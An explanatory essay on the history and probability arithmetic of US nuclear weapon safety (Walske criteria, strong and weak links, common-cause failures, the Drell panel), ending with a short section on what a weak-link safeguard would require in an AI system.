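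Random sampling gives unsteady estimates even at higher probabilities. For the 16-compartment object with two weak links, Helton and colleagues ran a million draws by each of two sampling methods. The estimates were 1.6 and 1 in 100,000, equivalent to 16 and 10 losses. Direct numerical integration gave 1.27 in 100,000 with far less computing. Analysts can improve the sampling by deliberately drawing more tough weak links and poor strong links, then giving those draws less weight to compensate. But a poor choice of draws can make the estimate worse, and the technique gave little advantage in the simple 2004 example. In this work, random sampling serves mainly as an independent check on the integrals.

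Faster computing does not help if the tails of the distributions are wrong. Analysts often describe failure temperatures with a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has no upper or lower limit. It therefore gives a small probability to weak links that survive temperatures no real one could, and to strong links that fail when they are cold. These errors hardly matter when the PLOAS is a few per cent. But only about one value in a million lies more than 4.75 standard deviations above the average of a normal distribution, so a very small PLOAS may come almost entirely from failure temperatures that have never been seen in a test.

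Helton and colleagues warn that they have seen serious errors in important analyses caused by using such distributions without cutting off the tails. In their fire example, they cut off the normal distributions at the lowest and highest 1 per cent. But the cut-off is an assumption about rare parts, and it can change the result. If the weak link's range in the 2004 example ended at 480 degrees instead of 600, PLOAS would be exactly zero.

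## How designers support a claim of one in a million

The limit that a weapon must meet in an accident comes from the letter that Carl Walske sent to the Atomic Energy Commission on 14 March 1968. Wolfgang reprints the passage, which limits the probability that component malfunctions will cause a premature nuclear detonation:

- In normal environments, the probability must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
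- In abnormal environments, it must not exceed one in a million per exposure or accident.

Both limits apply until the weapon receives its prearm signal, which it needs before it can arm and fire. In the letter, this signal was the acceleration of launch. Brewer lists looser limits of 1 in 1,000 for bombs and 1 in 10,000 for warheads between the prearm signal and the arming of the firing set. Designers are supposed to delay that arming until the weapon is as close to its target as they can reliably manage.

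Engineers call these limits the Walske criteria, and the Department of Defense still uses the same two numbers.

### Why the limit assumes an accident

Before 1968, according to Weaver, some agencies calculated the chance that a weapon would detonate if an accident happened, while others also counted the chance of the accident. "One in a million" could therefore describe weapons that differed greatly in safety. Suppose a weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in a serious accident during its service. If analysts include that chance, the weapon meets a limit of one in a million even if one in every thousand such accidents would set it off. Walske's wording excludes that chance, so the limit is one detonation in a million accidents, which is a thousand times stricter.

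Designers also had to settle how many weapons and how many years a probability covered before they could compare a design with it. A chance of one in a million per weapon becomes about one in a hundred for a stockpile of 10,000, and a yearly chance grows about thirtyfold over a service life of 30 years. Weaver mentions an early Defense Department study that would have allowed a yearly chance of an accidental nuclear explosion of 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. Another study estimated a chance of one in 10 million for a single weapon over a lifetime in storage.

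Assuming that an accident has happened also separates the designers' job from the military's. The Air Force decides how often bombs fly, while designers control only how a bomb responds to a crash. If a bomb's safety depended partly on a low crash rate, the bomb would become less safe whenever the Air Force flew more bombers during a crisis.

The limit still allows some risk. If each of the 32 American accidents between 1950 and 1980 had involved one weapon that just met the limit, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation would have been about 1 in 31,000.

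The current rule is still ambiguous because it refers to a "credible" accident, and Cooper points out that this word has no precise mathematical meaning. Analysts can calculate a weapon's response to a fire of known size, but someone has to decide which fires are credible. A weapon can therefore meet the limit and still be unsafe in an accident that nobody judged credible.

### Why accidents and tests cannot prove it

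The 32 accidents without a nuclear detonation are weak evidence for so small a probability. If the true chance of a detonation had been 9 per cent per accident, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of no detonations in 32 accidents. The record alone cannot confidently rule out a chance 90,000 times higher than Walske's limit. The record is even weaker evidence about modern weapons, since many of those accidents involved removable capsules or designs without strong links.

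Malcolm Jones of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which is responsible for British warheads, reaches a similar conclusion in *Chasing the Black Swan* (2023). He writes that the British weapons' history without a major safety event comes "nowhere near" proving that they meet the required standard. He quotes the captain of the Titanic, who told a newspaper in 1907 that he had never been in an accident worth speaking about.

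The same arithmetic limits testing. If a part fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim 95 per cent confidence that a part meets its failure limit, engineers need enough tests that a part exactly at the limit would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time. The table shows how many tests that takes if the part passes every one.

| Limit on failure | Tests for 50 per cent confidence | Tests for 95 per cent confidence |
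|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 700 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 700,000 | About 3 million |

Brewer gives 700 tests as the figure for a single safety subsystem, such as a strong link and its protections. Fifty per cent confidence is a low standard, because a subsystem exactly at the limit would pass all 700 tests half the time. Wolfgang estimates that verifying one in a million directly would require testing tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than anyone would ever build for the weapons themselves. That estimate is optimistic, because by the formula above, 100,000 tests without a failure would give less than 10 per cent confidence.

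The 700 tests would also cover only one set of conditions. A different kind of fire, or the same fire after a crash, would need its own series. Donnell adds that these tests are prohibitively expensive, that some need facilities that do not exist, and that they often destroy the hardware. A strong link that has been through a furnace cannot go into a weapon, so engineers have to assume that the untested links are like the tested ones. Donnell concludes that no number of destructive tests could be enough, because accident conditions are so uncertain.

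### What Sandia argues instead

Brewer states that nuclear safety is "asserted" and that a standard test programme cannot prove that a weapon meets the numerical limits. Sandia bases the assertion on engineering design, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement.

Designers rely as far as possible on passive parts and material properties, because a few tests of these can support a broad conclusion. If ten samples of an alloy melt at the same temperature, engineers can expect the alloy to melt in any fire that heats it to that temperature, whereas burning ten complete weapons would reveal little about a fire of a different shape. Brewer requires that designers be able to identify the property that makes a part safe, analyse and test it, reproduce it in manufacture and verify it in the finished product. Donnell therefore wants designers to demonstrate safety without defining each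 accident precisely.

Designers also limit the number of parts that safety depends on. Fault trees help them identify the parts whose failure would matter most, though Sandia had found the method unreliable for calculating the risk from a whole damaged weapon. According to Donnell, the parts identified this way get stricter control over design changes, extra checks of materials and manufacturing, and sampling throughout the weapon's time in the stockpile.

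To avoid missing a hazard, Brewer recommends working from the inside out. The analyst starts with the smallest assembly that could be dangerous, such as the explosive around the nuclear material, and lists every kind of energy that could set it off. The next step is to add the detonators and repeat the exercise, and so on until the weapon is complete. This method also covers weapons that are only partly assembled or that a crash has partly torn apart.

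None of these steps produces the figure of one in a million, which comes from multiplication. A weapon has three safety subsystems, one for normal environments and two for abnormal ones, and Sandia asserts that each fails with a probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. In ordinary handling all three protect the weapon, and multiplying their probabilities gives one in a billion. In an accident, designers assume that the ordinary safety switch is lost. The two remaining subsystems then give

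1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Both of Walske's numbers can therefore be met by subsystems that are each only a thousandth as demanding as the accident limit.

### When one cause defeats both

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. In general, the chance that two subsystems, A and B, both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where the last term is the chance that B fails in those cases where A has already failed. If that chance is still 1 in 1,000, the total is one in a million. If it rises to 1 in 100, because whatever ruined A often ruins B as well, the total is 1 in 100,000. Cooper accordingly calls the multiplication "not defensible" without independence.

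A small shared weakness is enough to break the limit. Suppose that each subsystem fails in 1 of every 1,000 accidents, and that 1 per cent of those failures have a cause that always defeats both. That cause alone contributes

0.01 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,

which is ten times the limit. Failures with separate causes add almost another one in a million. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

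| Share of each subsystem's failures with a common cause | Chance that both subsystems fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 per cent | 2 in a million |
| 1 per cent | 11 in a million |
| 10 per cent | 101 in a million |

Adding a third subsystem of the same quality does not solve this. It would reduce the chance that all three fail from separate causes to about one in a billion, but a cause that defeats all three would still contribute 1 in 100,000. Making each subsystem ten times better would help more, because if 1 per cent of failures were still shared, the common cause would contribute one in a million, which is right at the limit. Sandia's aim of making each subsystem much better than 1 in 1,000 therefore leaves a little room for imperfect independence.

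Measuring the rate of shared failures directly is as impractical as measuring the total failure rate. If 1 per cent of failures are shared, engineers would expect one joint failure in about 100,000 tests of the two subsystems together. Designers who multiply the subsystems' failure probabilities therefore replace a claim that nobody can test with two claims that are easier to support and a judgement that the subsystems fail independently. Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, acknowledges that this judgement is subjective where data are sparse and warns analysts not to rely on it without a rigorous technical basis.

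### Designing for independence

Two subsystems can fail from one cause in different ways. In one of Brewer's examples, lightning strikes a system, and one part short-circuits, another burns, a third melts and a solenoid moves to an unsafe position. Engineers who look only for identical failures could miss the common cause. They also have to look for chains, in which one failure causes the next. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) divides related failures into those with a common external cause and those that cascade.

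Making the subsystems different from each other is the main defence. Jones ranks the ways of doing it, from best to worst:

1. The subsystems work on entirely different principles.
2. They share a principle but apply it in very different ways.
3. They share a principle, but engineers have built each to its own design.
4. They share a principle or a design, but their materials differ and come from separate suppliers.

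By this ranking, the W76-1 warhead, with one electrical and one magnetic strong link, has a better case for independence than a weapon with two magnetic ones.

Brewer adds differences in timing and position. In his example, one interlock moves against a thick fluid and takes 10 seconds. The second can operate only after the first, and its spring-loaded pin locks again unless the interlock operates within 300 milliseconds. A steady force might eventually move the slow interlock, and a sudden jolt might move the fast one, but an accident would have to produce both, in that order.

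He also suggests checking for hidden connections between two safety features by asking whether engineers would have to modify both if they changed the energy or information that enables them. If so, the two may depend on something in common. This check can reveal a connection in the design, but not a bad batch of metal or a faulty inspection procedure.

Failures can still be dependent even if the parts themselves vary independently. For example, two strong links that share a weak link give less protection than multiplying their failure probabilities implies, as shown in the earlier calculations of which link fails first.

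### Sagan's critique

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that organizations tend to overestimate how much safety they gain by adding safeguards. His 1993 book, *The limits of safety*, uses formerly classified archives to document close calls with American nuclear weapons. His 1995 conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, summarizes the argument and gives three reasons to expect severe limits on safety. Nuclear organizations are so complex that extra safety devices often create hidden common-mode failures, in which one cause makes several parts fail in the same way. Their parts are also tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to others. And their members have parochial interests, which limit what they learn from accidents.

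In a passage reprinted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (Milan, 2016), Sagan writes that the military did worse at nuclear safety than people knew during the Cold War, but better than they should have expected. He attributes the problems he found to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than to incompetence. If he is right, better staff and stricter procedures would reduce the risk without removing its source.

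In 2004 Sagan applied the argument to guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warning that adding guards can increase the danger they are meant to reduce. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) names the three mechanisms in Sagan's account: common-mode error, social shirking (people relax because they expect others to do the work) and overcompensation (people take more risks because they feel protected). Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a simple security system supported two of the three hypotheses. This shows that the argument can hold under plausible assumptions, but not how strong the effects are among real guards.

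Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees with Sagan that guards are unlike redundant technical components because they affect each other's performance. Shirking and overcompensation therefore apply mainly to the people who design, build and inspect strong links, since a link does not become less reliable through carelessness when another is added. The links themselves can still fail from a hidden common cause, as several switches did in the fall at Goldsboro.

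Yellman argued that an earlier article in *Risk Analysis*, the journal that published Sagan's piece on guards, overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. The worked example above supports part of each view. Even when 1 per cent of failures share a cause, adding the second subsystem makes a loss about 90 times less likely. That is a large benefit, but only about a tenth of what multiplying the subsystems' failure probabilities would suggest.

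### The designers' replies

Weapon designers accept much of this critique. *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (Brewer, 2009) lists common-mode failure, social shirking and overcompensation as reasons people overestimate independence. Brewer notes that a checker is much more likely to make an error than the person who did the work, because checkers do not expect to find many mistakes. As an example of overcompensation, he mentions managers who speed up production after adding inspectors.

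Their main reply is that they use few safeguards. Jones responds to the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose account of why complex and tightly coupled systems fail resembles Sagan's. Jones writes that a warhead's parts are necessarily connected, but that a fault can progress towards arming only if a unique set of authorizing conditions is present. He prefers a small number of strong, dissimilar safety systems, because each addition makes the weapon more complex and creates more possible paths to failure. This answers Sagan's point about extra devices better than his point about organizations, since it has little to do with how people build and maintain the weapon.

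Jones gives human procedures the lowest place in the safety argument because, he writes, people are "seldom truly independent". He cites the unauthorized transfer of nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana in August 2007. A strong link should protect a weapon in a crash even if everyone who handled it that day made a mistake. But Jones acknowledges that engineered safeguards still depend on people to design, manufacture, inspect and maintain them. If the same badly trained inspector approves both strong links, the difference between their designs may not help.

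Organizational independence is meant to catch such errors. Brewer describes a Sandia department, founded in 1968, that assesses weapon safety from design to dismantlement. It has its own funding and managers, reports directly to the laboratory's executives, and can challenge any aspect of a weapon's safety. This arrangement addresses the problem of parochial interests by reducing the pressure that a project manager could otherwise put on an assessor whose budget or promotion depended on the project.

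Assessors are a redundant check too, so designers might relax because they expect someone else to find their mistakes. Sandia's division of responsibility partly guards against this. According to Donnell, only the designers are responsible for proving that a design is safe, and everyone else challenges the proof. Jones describes a similar arrangement in Britain, where one group makes the safety case, another challenges it and a third decides. He adds a fourth group, scientists who keep looking for problems that routine reviews would miss.

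These arrangements are better than letting designers approve their own work, but the reviewers are still not fully independent. Sandia's assessors belong to the same laboratory as its designers and may share their training and assumptions, and Jones warns against groupthink. He and Brewer are also describing how their own institutions are supposed to work, which is weaker evidence than an outside study of how often reviewers find serious faults.

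Laboratories can also lose design knowledge. Weaver writes that they lost much of their experience between the early 1990s, when new weapon design ended, and the mid-2000s, when work on the W76-1 began. The new engineers had to work out why their predecessors had made certain choices. For example, two parts might be made of different materials so that they fail independently, and an engineer who doesn't know this might replace both with the same improved alloy.

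### What the number means

One in a million is a requirement that designers divide among subsystems, not an observed frequency. Sandia starts with Walske's limit, assigns 1 in 1,000 to each of two subsystems, and gathers reasons to believe that each meets its share. The reliability of the combined figure depends on four assumptions: that the accident is one the designers considered credible, that the materials behave as expected, that workers built the parts as designed, and that almost no failures share a cause.

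For this reason Jones does not rely on the calculation alone. He thinks a design with several independent barriers protects better against unforeseen dangers, and he adds a cautious numerical estimate because society wants to know how large the risk is. The estimate also lets engineers compare designs and see which assumption matters most.

The estimate can change without an accident or any change to the weapons. If an inspector discovered that one manufacturing flaw caused 1 per cent of each strong link's failures, the estimate in the worked example would rise from 1 to 11 in a million, and weapons that had met the limit would no longer meet it.

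## Slow adoption and the hazards the links do not address

Carl Walske set the limit of one in a million in 1968, and by 1972 Sandia had a design meant to meet it. The first weapon to use the design, the Air Force's B61-5 bomb, entered the stockpile in 1977. At the start of 1990, 48 per cent of American nuclear weapons still lacked it. These figures come from the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by a three-physicist panel led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University. The panel called the design relatively simple and inexpensive, so engineering difficulty does not explain the delay.

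### How a safety part can cause a dud

Firing energy must pass through every strong link, so if one jams shut after the crew has sent the right signal, the weapon will not detonate. For safety, most strong links are also designed to lock permanently after one wrong event, so a garbled transmission could disable a weapon in wartime as well as in an accident. A weak link can also fail too soon. Lowering the temperature at which a capacitor melts gives more protection in a fire, but it also reduces the heat the weapon can survive on the way to its target.

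Suppose each of two strong links fails to open once in 1,000 uses. The links would then make about two in every 1,000 weapons duds. That is a fifth of the one-in-a-hundred failure rate that planners accepted in the early 1950s, and an officer responsible for destroying a target could reasonably object. The military can offset a few duds by assigning a second weapon to an important target, but it has no such remedy for an accidental nuclear detonation.

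The Army made the reliability argument in the late 1950s, when it resisted Sandia's sensing switches for missile warheads. Weaver writes that even in the 1970s and 1980s, safety changes that design engineers considered urgent routinely took years or decades to get military approval and funding from Congress.

A safety measure could also make operations harder for crews without making the warhead any less likely to work. Stevens describes a 1972 dispute over Safeguard, the Army's system for shooting down incoming missiles. Its Sprint interceptor had to launch very quickly, so its designers had connected the launch functions in parallel. A safety team found that a single short circuit from a generator could burn open a normally closed safety switch and set off those functions. Engineers corrected this fault but could not fix every unpredictable circuit before deployment, so a new rule barred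 crews from connecting the warhead until the missile was about to go into its silo.

Official policy put military needs ahead of safety in such disputes. A 1984 Pentagon directive called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", but did not specify how much range, speed or reliability a service should give up for safety.

### Peurifoy's review and the Fowler letter

Robert Peurifoy, who had proposed the unique signal in the 1960s, became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He required the new safety design in all new weapons, which were under his control, but the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission had to agree to changes to weapons already in military hands.

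By the end of that year Peurifoy had reviewed the stockpile and concluded that the older weapons carried by aircraft posed a high risk. Many were on quick reaction alert, loaded on aircraft that could take off at short notice. According to Stevens, he proposed refitting the B28, B43 and B57 bombs and an early model of the B61.

Sandia's senior managers heard the proposal on 1 February 1974, and their reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued that a retrofit would suggest Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. The argument about replacement was stronger than the one about Sandia's reputation, because refitting a bomb shortly before its retirement reduces the risk only briefly. But it depended on the replacements arriving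 soon, and some of the older bombs were still in service in 1990.

In April Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took the proposal to Major General Ernest Graves, who directed military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission. Graves did not act on it, so on 15 November Fowler put the warning on record in a formal letter to him. Fowler recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon over the next ten years and replacing four others with new designs. He also asked the Commission to recommend that, until then, these weapons be kept on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

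Stevens describes the response as mostly delay disguised as detailed safety studies, but he praises the technical quality of the main study, which the Pentagon and the Commission's successor agency began in 1975. Even a good study could still postpone a decision that Peurifoy thought the evidence already justified. Sandia kept showing its burned circuit boards to officials, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had attended the briefings.

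In 1985 a presidential task group under William Clark found it "distressing" that the government had identified in 1973 ways to improve the stockpile but had not begun modifying weapons until 1984. By 1988 technicians had fitted improved safety parts to the B28 and B53 bombs on alert, though these still did not meet the modern criteria.

### Damascus and Grand Forks

Two accidents in one week of September 1980 strengthened Peurifoy's case. On 15 September a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons. An expert told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that a wind from the other direction could have made the accident worse than Chernobyl, presumably because the fire could have scattered plutonium.

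Three days later, a repairman working in a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket. It fell about 70 feet, bounced into the missile and caused a leak in a pressurized fuel tank. As Weaver recounts, fuel vapour exploded eight and a half hours later, early on 19 September. The explosion killed one airman, injured 21 other people and threw the missile's nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. A recovery team found the warhead intact and detected no radioactive contamination.

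Neither accident can be used to estimate how likely an older weapon was to detonate, because the fire at Grand Forks never reached the weapons and the Damascus warhead survived only one explosion. But both showed that severe accidents could still happen after airborne alert ended in 1968, since a fully armed bomber or missile could also burn on the ground. Weaver adds a more recent example. In 2008, a maintenance crew investigating a faulty sensor at a Minuteman III silo belonging to F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming found that a fire had destroyed cables leading to the missile five days earlier, without anyone noticing.

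### The Drell panel

A second review, led by the security consultant Gordon Moe, warned in 1988 that attention to safety had waned. In the spring of 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, and Peurifoy had half an hour to brief him. Glenn took the matter to the Secretary of Energy. A year later, newspaper articles made the dispute public.

Energy Department officials told a Senate committee in May 1990 that all the weapons were now safe. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reports that they also acknowledged that safety problems could cause several types of warhead to burst open and scatter radioactive debris, and that testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut their assurance. The following month, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers, off alert.

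The House Armed Services Committee's panel reported in December that experts had been raising concerns about the SRAM-A's W69 warhead since 1974. They feared a fire aboard a loaded bomber during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into bombers parked near a runway. The panel did not think Cheney's order was enough, because the missiles remained in reserve and the Air Force might load them again in a crisis, when crews would be under great stress.

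The panel also criticized how the government reviewed safety. The two existing review groups always had a chairman from the service that would use the weapon, and most of their members reported to that service. An officer who raised a problem could therefore be risking his career. The panel recommended separate teams that would look for faults in every weapon and could take unresolved disputes directly to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. In such a dispute, the weapon should have to be proven safe, and a lack of evidence that it was unsafe should not be enough.

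The nuclear safety record of American weapons had been perfect for 45 years when the physicist Kidder reported to Congress in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*. The other side could point to this record, but it was too short to show that the weapons met Walske's limit.

Cost was a better argument for waiting. Weaver writes that almost every weapon in the 1970s stockpile needed some alteration to meet the new standard fully, and that the laboratories were as reluctant as the Pentagon to pay for the work. New weapons included the safety design from the start, so spending money on old ones could delay a safer replacement. For weapons in storage, where a crash or fuel fire was less likely, waiting for retirement may have been sensible.

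The delay was harder to defend for weapons on alert. Fowler had asked the government in his letter to limit the alert missions of unsafe weapons until it could fix them. Limiting missions required no new hardware, but it would have left fewer weapons ready to launch at short notice, which was a real military drawback in 1974. When Cheney took the SRAM-A off alert, the Cold War was ending and that drawback mattered less.

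According to a tribute to Peurifoy summarized by Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), a group critical of weapons spending, it took twelve years, two high-level reviews and one journalist's exposé before the last of the weapons he considered unsafe left alert and the stockpile. Counting from the Fowler letter, more than fifteen years passed before the SRAM-A came off alert.

### Preventing the scatter of plutonium

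Strong links and weak links do not stop a fire or impact from setting off a weapon's chemical explosive directly, which is how the accidents at Palomares and Thule spread plutonium. The House Armed Services Committee's panel estimated that such an explosion in one typical weapon could contaminate about 100 square kilometres downwind, and cited published estimates of the clean-up cost that started at about half a billion dollars. If the weapon burned without exploding, it would contaminate about one square kilometre, because a fire produces fewer particles small enough to lodge in the lungs.

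Preventing the explosion is therefore the most valuable step. Insensitive high explosive, which entered the stockpile in 1979, is very hard to detonate by accident. According to the panel, conventional explosive detonates at an impact speed of about 100 miles per hour, and the insensitive kind at 1,200 to 1,300. A bomb that falls without its parachute would probably hit the ground at between those speeds, so insensitive explosive could have prevented the explosions at Palomares.

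A fire-resistant pit addresses the smaller hazard that remains, using a continuous shell to hold molten plutonium in place. The designs of 1990 could withstand a jet-fuel fire of about 1,000 degrees Celsius for several hours, but burning missile propellant is much hotter and might destroy the shell. An explosion would also destroy the shell, so the panel thought such pits worthwhile only in weapons with insensitive explosive.

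Only a quarter of the stockpile had insensitive explosive in 1990. Pound for pound it has about two-thirds of the energy of the conventional kind, so a weapon needs more of it. Nuclear artillery shells had little room to spare because they had to fit a gun barrel 155 millimetres or 8 inches across. The Navy had more choice with the W88 warhead for its Trident II submarine missile, and in 1983 it chose conventional explosive. To use the insensitive kind, it would have had to accept one of three losses:

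- a modest reduction in the yield of each warhead
- a reduction of perhaps 10 per cent in the missile's maximum range
- seven warheads on each missile instead of eight.

The Navy considered the safety benefit minor, since its missiles were kept at sea or at isolated bases. The panel was less confident, because the warheads on a Trident II sit in a ring around its third-stage motor, which contains propellant that can detonate. If a crew dropped the missile while loading it, the motor might detonate and its fragments might strike a warhead in several places at once. One-point safety does not cover that case, so the panel could not rule out a nuclear yield in addition to scattered plutonium.

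A propellant that is very hard to detonate would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 per cent. Crews could also eliminate this danger without changing the design, by loading the missile first and attaching the warheads afterwards. The panel called for a policy review and better data rather than an immediate redesign. It also pointed out that if arms treaties reduced the number of warheads on each missile, a safer version could fly even farther than the existing one.

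Changing the explosive also changes the nuclear design, which then needs testing. Kidder estimated that bringing the rest of the stockpile up to modern safety standards would take 10 to 20 nuclear tests. The United States later stopped underground testing, and Weaver lists this among the limits on what designers can now improve.

The government could also reduce the danger by moving weapons differently. In the 1970s, a study of the energy agency's own shipments found that aircraft crashes at take-off and landing were the main threat, and the agency stopped flying weapons that contained plutonium. Stevens recounts that Colonel Marvin Sullivan of the Defense Nuclear Agency, by contrast, proposed putting more weapons on each military aircraft to reduce the number of flights and save about $18 million a year. Laboratory experts objected that each crash would then be worse. If an aircraft carries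 twice as much plutonium on half as many flights, the average amount exposed to crashes stays the same, but the worst possible accident is twice as large. The Pentagon shelved the proposal.

Nuclear weapons accidents have scattered plutonium but have never caused a nuclear detonation. Yet in 1990 there was no numerical limit on the chance of scattering plutonium. The three numerical safety criteria in the Department of Defense's handbook still apply only to detonation, for which designers have a target of one in a million.

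The Drell panel also recommended studying weapons that keep a hardened capsule of plutonium apart from the explosive until the crew arms them. This would restore some of the protection that weapons lost with the sealed pit in 1957. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written in the 1990s by the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy organization, accepts that some risk of scattering plutonium will always remain. It argues that the simplest remedies are safer handling and a smaller arsenal.

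### False warnings and deliberate misuse

A strong link checks whether the right signal has arrived, not whether anyone had a good reason to send it. If a President ordered an attack because of a false warning, crews would send the real signal and the missiles would follow their intended paths, so both strong links would open as designed. The weak links would not help either, because nothing would have overheated or crushed them.

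The Department of Defense defines weapon safety as preventing a nuclear detonation under all circumstances except when the President directs one. The definition therefore does not cover a detonation that the President orders by mistake. Preventing such an order depends on reliable warning sensors and communications, and on the judgement of the people who interpret them.

Weaver suggests that engineers could apply lessons from weapon safety to the command system, so that it produces fewer false alarms without blocking genuine orders. Command messages raise the same conflict between "always" and "never" as the firing current in a warhead. Weaver also cites a 2012 workshop held by two scientific organizations. One participant said that safety was "not something I lose sleep over", and the group worried more about command and control, security and cost than about the safety of the warheads.

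The links also do not protect against deliberate misuse. The strong link's pattern is usually not secret, so the link cannot distinguish an authorized operator from anyone else who can send it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Safety and Security* separates safety parts, which keep energy from reaching the nuclear explosive unintentionally, from security, which means denying an adversary access to the weapon and its internal features. The military adds guards, background checks and a rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon.

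Many weapons also have coded locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from using the weapon without secret information. The Drell panel was satisfied with these locks on Air Force weapons. It observed that the order to launch from the Navy's missile submarines came from outside, but that in 1990 the crew could physically launch the missiles without any outside information.

Stevens describes how hard it could be to get such a weakness fixed. In a 1970 review of the submarine-launched Polaris missile, safety specialists concluded that a knowledgeable crew member might be able to launch a missile by tampering with the metal shields around its launch circuits. The Navy proposed some immediate measures, and two of the three members who had raised the concern withdrew their support. The third, Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission, persisted and demonstrated how easily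 someone could get through the shields. The Navy eventually spent millions of dollars changing its equipment and procedures.

### The stockpile since 1990

Retiring older weapons achieved much of what Peurifoy had wanted from retrofits, because it raised the share of the stockpile with modern safety parts without any modifications. The Los Alamos Study Group credits retirements with helping to resolve most of the Drell panel's concerns. Despite its criticism of the weapons programme, the group considered every weapon that the United States planned to keep under the START II treaty fully protected against an accidental nuclear explosion.

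The Department of Defense states in the 2020 edition of its handbook that all American warheads meet the safety criteria for normal and abnormal environments, but that not every type has every available safety feature, because designers trade safety features against performance. It presents ENDS as the modern design and says that modern requirements call for two independent strong links in each firing set. This strongly suggests that the whole stockpile now uses ENDS, but the official assurance is only that the weapons meet the criteria. Some types still lack insensitive explosive because it would make them too heavy or too large for their military purpose.

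Further improvements come mainly through life-extension programmes, in which the laboratories replace ageing parts to keep a weapon in service. In 2014 Weaver expected the refurbished weapons to have more sophisticated strong and weak links than the first generation. The B61-12 bomb received new links of both kinds, but the programme dropped larger safety changes because of their projected cost and development time. Refurbished weapons also often have to reuse nuclear material and other old components. Weaver expected later programmes to make similarly small improvements.

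Peurifoy, who died in 2017, opposed the B61-12 programme. In emails quoted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, he objected to spending $10–15 billion on a bomb that nobody had shown to be broken. He also warned that changes to the explosive and nuclear parts could introduce new faults. This is consistent with his position in the 1970s, when he used damaged hardware to show that the older weapons had a specific defect. In his view, no comparable evidence supported the B61-12 programme.

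Engineers at Sandia are now trying to simplify the safety parts. Sandia National Laboratories' *Developing new and improved safety technology for nuclear weapons* (2026) describes a research project called Time-Resolved Elastodynamic Discrimination, or TRUE-D, which has produced new materials that help control the signals and power a weapon needs to operate. Sandia presents these materials as a reliable alternative to more complex mechanical safety systems, and aims to make safety systems cheaper and faster to develop. The announcement does not explain the mechanism, but elastodynamics is the study of how waves and vibrations move through solids, so TRUE-D may tell signals apart by their effect on a material.

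Sandia tested the TRUE-D hardware on SkyFox, a low-cost experimental vehicle for hypersonic flight, and reports promising results. The National Nuclear Security Administration plans to integrate the technology into future systems, though Sandia does not name a weapon that will use it.

A part made from such a material could ease the old conflict between safety and reliability, because a simpler device would have fewer ways to jam. It could also make a weapon's two links more independent if one used the new material and the other remained mechanical. But a flight test mainly shows how a device behaves in normal conditions. To replace a strong link, the material must also keep energy out after a fire or a crash, and Sandia's announcement reports no tests of that. Engineers would have to heat and crush the material and measure how it changes, as Stan Spray's group did with circuit boards half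 a century ago.

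## What a weak link in an AI system would have to be

No published work appears to have worked out what a weak link would be in an AI system, though several writers have connected nuclear weapon safety with other technologies. In a newsletter about weapon safety devices, Crawford (2023) observes that life-safety systems and robotics use similar concepts. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) comes closer. It proposes layered defence for the most capable AI models and cites Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety as one example of the approach, alongside methods from aviation, chemical plants and biosecurity. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) borrows both layered defence and fail-safes from safety engineering, and describes fail-safes as features that help systems fail gracefully.

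The Sandia design adds weak links to layered defence. Extra layers put more obstacles between a hazard and its victims, but only a weak link removes the hazard before the last layer fails. No engineering standard exists for weak links in AI systems, so the requirements have to be adapted from Sandia's.

### Translating the requirements

The AI models behind modern chatbots consist mainly of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model can do. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model or change its behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Developers build some safeguards into the weights and put others in separate programs, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests.

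| Requirement | In a weapon | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| An essential part | The capacitor that fires the detonators | Something the model cannot do the dangerous task without, such as certain weights, a secret key or a particular chip |
| A shared stress | Fire heats the capacitor and the strong link | Whatever defeats the safeguard also reaches the essential part |
| A lower breaking point | The capacitor fails at a lower temperature | It takes less tampering to destroy the ability than to remove the safeguard |
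| Irreversibility | A melted capacitor does not recover | Restoring the ability costs about as much as building it from nothing |

Weapon designers know which parts are essential because they put them there. In an AI model, training determines where an ability sits and usually spreads it over many weights. A model that has lost one way of doing a task may also be able to do it another way.

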